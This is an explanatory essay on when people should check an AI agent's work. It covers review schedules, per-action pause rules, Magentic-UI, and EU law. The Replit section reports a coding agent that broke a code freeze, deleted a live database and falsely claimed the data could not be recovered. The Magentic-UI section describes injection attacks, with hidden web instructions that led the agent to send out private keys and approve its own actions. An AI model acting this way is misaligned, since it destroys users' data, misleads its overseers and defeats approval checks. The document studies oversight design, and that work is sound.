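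This older research also accounted for inspectors missing things, which Zhou and colleagues leave out. *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process* covers where to place imperfect inspections on a production line, and *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* covers when to carry out inspections that are unreliable and take time. In one of Kaio and Osaki's examples, an inspection misses 10% of failures and never raises a false alarm. The best plan is to inspect first after 15.1 units of time and then every 13.4. The later gaps are shorter because a clean result doesn't prove that the machine is working.

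An error missed at an agent's checkpoint could be worse than one missed on a machine. In Zhou and colleagues' model, a user who finds something wrong searches only the steps since the last check. If she wrongly approved step 3, she will start looking at step 4 and may never find the cause. More checks give her more chances to notice a problem, but after each one she no longer searches the steps before it. The three Overcooked trials in which people couldn't find the first error suggest that diagnosis is hard even without a false approval. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) found a similar difficulty in AI reviewers, which were noticeably worse at locating the first error in longer runs.

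### Early checks and widening gaps

The largest savings in the experiment came from catching early errors. Luo and Ding's later paper, *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026), gives another reason to check early. It models a person who can review a long piece of work only a fixed number of times. The agent drifts further from what the person wants the longer it works alone, and each review takes longer because there is more to read. Luo and Ding prove that the gaps between reviews should then never get shorter. The gaps should be nearly equal if reading takes no time, and all the reviews should come at the very beginning if reading time grows fast enough.

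The experiments add little to the mathematical case for this. Agents wrote the related-work sections of 40 research papers and built ten web pages, each in ten stages with three reviews. Language models stood in for the human reviewers and also graded the results. The related-work sections scored 5.06 out of ten when reviewed after stages 1, 4 and 9, and 5.05 when reviewed after stages 7, 8 and 9. The early schedule was cheaper, almost by definition, because the reviewer had less to read. Web pages reviewed late scored worse than those on most of the other schedules. But only the late schedule, of the five tested, broke the rule about gaps, so the experiments can't show much about how the gaps should grow.

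The gaps between checks can also widen as an agent keeps succeeding. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting with a cautious estimate of the agent's success rate and raising it after each correct step, which would make checks less frequent in their model. *Cadence* (2026) does something similar for coding agents, using software to inspect the work. It lengthens the interval by a fixed amount, up to a maximum, after each inspection that finds only minor issues, and returns to the shortest interval after a serious one. This seems reasonable when the agent can redo faulty work. For a payment, a long record of success lowers p but leaves H unchanged, and the tenth payment might be much larger than the first nine.

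### Harm that redoing can't remove

Zhou and colleagues' model measures every mistake by the time needed to repair it. They acknowledge that a real mistake can lose money, embarrass someone or permanently delete a file, and they suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy. Their model also leaves out fatigue, since it assumes that a user's tenth check is as reliable as her first. The participants had good reason to stay alert because the sessions were short and six of the seven trials contained an error. They also had no other work to interrupt, unlike McFarlane and Latorella's pilots.

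The case for using intermediate checks to save time may also weaken. Zhou and colleagues cite success rates of about 30% on tasks with many steps, but these come from older models. In one of Canale and Soulis's tests, Qwen 3.8 Flash, a small 2026 model, completed 92% of the simulated shop's late-delivery tasks at the first attempt. With agents this reliable, a schedule designed only to save time will often have just one check, at the end.

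That is too late for irreversible actions, as *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) also argues. Even a check after every step can protect only the steps that follow, because in Zhou and colleagues' model the agent completes each step before the user looks at it.

In the two-step example, even a small harm can justify checking after each step instead of only at the end. Suppose step 1 is finding the customer's address, step 2 is sending her a confidential document, and redoing a step takes one minute. Checking after each step takes about 0.55 minutes longer than checking only at the end, which costs about 28 cents at the clerk's wage of $30 an hour. The address is wrong 20% of the time, so if the clerk catches 60% of wrong addresses, the check after step 1 prevents a misdirected document in 12% of runs. That is worth the added cost if sending the document to a stranger does more than about $2.30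 of harm.

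## Choosing and combining timings for different actions

Checking the address before the agent sends a document is worthwhile because nobody can take the document back afterward. Looking up an order needs no such check, so a company does better to choose a timing for each action than one for the whole agent.

### Sorting the shop's actions

The choice depends mainly on whether the shop can undo the action, how soon it has to happen, how often it happens, and when somebody could tell it was wrong. The table applies these criteria to the kitchenware shop, with invented volumes.

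| Action | Can the shop undo it? | How soon? | How often? | When would an error show? | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Nothing to undo | At once | 300 a day | When the agent proposes a refund | Read-only access, no review |
| Refund under $50 | Usually | Within a day | 60 a day | In a list of refunds | Daily limit, then a list the clerk reads before release |
| Refund to a new card | Rarely | Within a day | Two a day | When the clerk contacts the customer | Pause |
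| Email a customer | No | Within hours | 300 a day | In the draft | Fixed wording, or a held draft |
| Rewrite 2,000 product descriptions | Yes, from a saved copy | This week | Once a year | In the first few pages | Parallel feedback |
| Suspend an account a thief may be using | Yes | Within minutes | One a week | When the owner complains | Act first, review soon after |
| Delete an account | No | No hurry | Hardly ever | Perhaps never | No tool for it |

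Deleting accounts is the easiest case because the shop rarely needs to do it and can't undo it, so a person can do it by hand. The agent can suspend a suspected thief's account at once because the shop can restore it later. The product descriptions suit parallel feedback because a mistake such as giving sizes in inches would appear on the first page and repeat on all the others. A clerk who watches the first ten minutes can correct most of the job.

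The agent uses the same tool for both refund rows, so the pause rule has to depend on the amount and the card.

Emails are harder. The shop can't take an email back, which favours a pause, but reading 300 drafts at a minute each would take five hours a day. The shop can avoid most of that reading by handling two kinds of email differently. If an email only confirms a refund, software can put the amount and date into wording that the manager approved once. Any email that the agent words itself stays a draft for the clerk to read, which would take 40 minutes a day if there were 40 of them. The agent could still send the standard email to the wrong customer, so the harness should also compare the address with the order.

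An error in small refunds has to be caught before the shop pays, but it may be visible only when many refunds are read together. The forty copies of one photograph stood out only in a list of refunds the shop had already paid. If the agent holds the day's refunds until five o'clock and the clerk reads them together, she can notice such a pattern in time to stop the payments, though customers wait a few hours longer. Fraud spread over a month would still get through, so somebody should read a monthly list as well.

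Timing is hardest to choose when an action is both urgent and impossible to undo. Suppose a supplier writes that one of its kettles can catch fire. Each hour of delay puts customers at risk, but the shop can't take back a false warning to 5,000 people. The manager can shorten the pause by approving the wording of a recall notice in advance and putting somebody on call. That person then only has to confirm that the supplier's message is genuine and names a model the shop sold. The manager also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. Here the notice should probably go out, because a needless warning is less harmful than a fire.

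### Magentic-UI

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe a system that combines all four timings. Magentic-UI, the Microsoft web-browsing agent from the studies of how people check finished work, can also run code and handle files. Its user can step in as follows:

1. Before the run, the agent may ask a clarifying question. It then shows a plan in plain English, which the user can edit, and does nothing until she accepts it. She can also list the websites the agent may visit without asking.
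2. During the run, the agent pauses before actions that it may be unable to undo.
3. At any time, the user can watch the agent's browser, pause the agent, and take over the browser herself.
4. At the end, she can go through the steps behind the answer or ask follow-up questions.

In the third item, only the watching is fully parallel, because the agent stops while the user has control. But the user chooses when to take control, unlike at a pause point.

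The system decides when to pause using its developers' labels, which mark each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The user has to approve a file upload, which is always irreversible, but not scrolling, which never is. Clicking a button might open a menu or buy a sofa, so a language model decides whether to ask about each click. This sensibly limits the number of prompts, but a wrong label or a wrong decision by the model removes the pause without anybody noticing.

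After a run, the user can have the system turn what happened, including her corrections, into a saved plan that she can reuse for similar tasks.

Mozannar and colleagues tested whether human help improved results on 162 tasks from GAIA, a collection of questions that require research on the web, in files or with code. A language model played the user and could comment on the plan, answer the agent's requests for help, and supply an answer if the agent had none.

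| Setting | Tasks completed | Tasks in which the agent asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 30.3% | None |
| Simulated user with a stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| Simulated user with extra information on the task | 51.9% | 10% |

The improvement from 30.3% to 51.9% is about 35 tasks, but the better-informed simulated user supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, or about 29. If most of those answers were right, much of the gain came from the user doing the task instead of guiding the agent. The simulated user's extra information was a human-written solution plan that often included the answer. Mozannar and colleagues tuned its instructions to keep it from revealing the answer, but it still did so in up to 6% of tasks. The low rate of requests for help also leaves out the time a real user would spend reviewing plans.

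They call the results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real users can step in whenever they like. That seems too confident, since real users also miss errors, answer late, and edit good plans into worse ones. The experiment also didn't switch the timings on and off separately, so we can't tell whether the plan or the later help contributed more to the results.

Twelve people also tried the system for an hour, on the same pizza, tuna and aquarium tasks as in the earlier study of errors. They rated its usability at 74.58 out of 100, but only five agreed that they would like to use it frequently. Their comments support choosing when to pause based on the type of action. Six thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, but four wanted to approve payments. Three found it excessive to have to approve a changed plan after requesting the change themselves.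 Four wanted a third option besides yes and no when the agent asked for approval.

Five users said they would want to run the agent in the background, and one said that watching it all the time "defeats the whole purpose". If most users feel this way, a live view of the browser won't prevent many mistakes unless they are alerted to look at it. On another set of web tasks, successful runs took a median of about 114 seconds and failed ones about 237, so an alert when a run takes unusually long would bring users back to many of the runs that need them, although some errors happen in the first minute.

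Mozannar and colleagues also tried 24 attacks on Magentic-UI, such as fake browser updates and web pages with hidden instructions. None worked with the standard protections. When the researchers disabled the protections, the agent followed hidden instructions to send out private keys, and even to log into its own control page and approve its own actions, which made the approval step of little use. The developers ran these tests themselves, and the results don't show how much of the protection came from people. Magentic-UI also keeps the agent in an isolated environment, with a browser that isn't logged into the user's accounts, and those limits work even if the user approves something she shouldn't.

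### What products offer and what people build

Many products let users combine timings. Of the 21 systems that Wang and colleagues examined as of April 2026, 16 offered scope limits, 15 offered approval during the run, and 14 offered written policies. At least 13 had both scope limits and approval, and the two are often designed to work together. OpenAI's Codex, for example, runs commands without approval inside an isolated environment and asks for approval only when a command needs to go outside it. Anthropic says a similar arrangement reduced approval prompts in Claude Code by 84%. Devin, also a coding agent, has one checkpoint for the plan and another for the finished pull request.

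By contrast, only 2.78% of the n8n workflows that Tang and colleagues studied had a person between the model's output and an outside action. Among workflows where they found a route from the model to an outside action, the figure was still only 3.9%.

These findings are compatible because Wang and colleagues counted the features that products offer, while Tang and colleagues counted the designs that used one. n8n would count as a system with approval because a workflow's author can add approval steps, even though nearly all the published workflows leave them out. Claude Code counts as having approval even for users who have switched off the prompts. Wang and colleagues worked from public documents, which can't show how often people use a product's features.

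The kind of work differs too. A programmer who gives a coding agent a task is often at her computer when it asks for permission. An n8n workflow may start when an email arrives at three in the morning, and a pause would leave it waiting until somebody wakes up. The person who built the workflow has also fixed most of the steps in advance, so there are fewer unexpected actions to approve. A workflow that can only write a summary to a spreadsheet may not need anyone to step in.

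Besides missing saved drafts, Tang and colleagues ignored vague words such as "review" and followed each route for at most six steps. But they counted a workflow if it had just one approved route, even if other routes led straight to an outside action.

Two of the workflows show a well-placed pause. In one, a model improves a submitted text, and a person receives it by Slack or email. If the person approves the text, it is published, and if they reject it, it goes down a separate path. The author also planned for no reply, in which case the text goes to a manager.

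The other workflow handles invoices. A model extracts the supplier, amounts and other details, then ordinary software repairs the format, removes duplicates and compares the invoice with existing records. Only ambiguous cases go to a person, who can mark the invoice as paid or unpaid, or archive it. This reserves people's attention for cases that need it, but the software can detect only certain problems. If the model reads $1,900 as $1,400 and nothing in the records contradicts it, the software won't flag the invoice and no one will review it.

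### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's coding agent by describing what he wanted and letting the agent write the code. Lemkin is the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. The main first-hand account is SaaStr's own, and it gives this sequence:

1. The test version and the live version of the app used the same database. Lemkin's team had assumed that they were separate.
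2. The team told the agent to stop changing code. It repeated its instructions many times, including eleven warnings in capital letters, but had no way to enforce them.
3. After about nine days, the agent's database queries came back empty. It then ran commands that deleted the live data, including records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.
4. The agent claimed that it had destroyed every version of the database and that recovery was impossible.
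5. The claim was false, and SaaStr recovered the data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion on 20 July. In a post quoted by NDTV, he called it "Unacceptable and should never be possible". According to SFist (2025), the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and had disregarded an instruction to show all proposed changes before making them. A language model can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything when asked, so these messages are weak evidence of why the agent ran the commands.

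The agent had clear written instructions before it started, and it broke them. Limiting it to a test database beforehand would have worked, because the same commands would have destroyed only test data. Replit made this separation between test and live databases the default within days. SaaStr's account suggests that the team would have wanted it from the start, but they didn't know it was missing.

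A blocking pause could also have prevented the deletion. The instruction to show changes first was in effect a request for one, but the agent could ignore it because the harness didn't hold its commands for approval. If it had, the result would have depended on Lemkin. He would probably have refused if the prompt had read "This will delete 1,206 records from your live database", but he might have approved a line of database code, especially after more than 100 hours of work with the agent.

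Parallel feedback would probably have come too late because a delete command can finish in seconds. Stopping the agent might still have prevented further damage.

Correction afterwards did work, though the agent's false claim nearly prevented it. Replit had already documented, as The Stack points out, that users could return to an earlier checkpoint and that this would also reverse database changes. People repairing an agent's mistake should therefore look for recovery options outside the agent's own messages.

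Besides separating the databases, Replit announced easier restoration, gave the agent access to Replit's documentation, and introduced a mode that lets the agent discuss plans but not change anything. SaaStr doubts that this mode is a real code freeze. It also recommends requiring approval before destructive commands, but its list of Replit's changes doesn't include such a requirement. Separate databases make approval less necessary during testing, but somebody still has to move finished work into the live app, and that would be a natural place for a pause.

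### Where the law sets the timing

Companies can't always choose the timing freely. If the shop uses an agent to decide which customers can pay in instalments, at least two laws in the European Union could affect when a person must be able to step in.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems, which include most systems for judging a person's creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them while they are in use. As appropriate to the risk, those people must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output, and to intervene or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar. They must therefore be able to step in during and after a run, but the article doesn't generally require them to approve each action beforehand. A safe halt matters for agents because stopping between two linked steps can leave a customer charged for an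 order that the agent has cancelled.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as by matching a face in a crowd with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This is blocking control over the action, even if the system keeps searching. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

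According to a July 2026 article in the National Law Review, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to listed uses such as credit assessment and biometric identification, and the later one to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A decision about an $80 refund would usually be too minor to qualify.

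The article allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises them. For decisions based on contract or consent, the person can obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The shop's agent could therefore refuse a customer at once, as long as a person reviewed the refusal if she asked. This is post-processing after the effect, and it helps only customers who know they can ask.

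The shop could instead have a clerk approve each refusal before the customer receives it, so that the decision is no longer solely automated. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, however, the clerk's involvement must be meaningful, and the clerk must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The shop would therefore have a weak defence if the clerk approved every refusal the agent proposed, even if the harness had recorded a pause each time.
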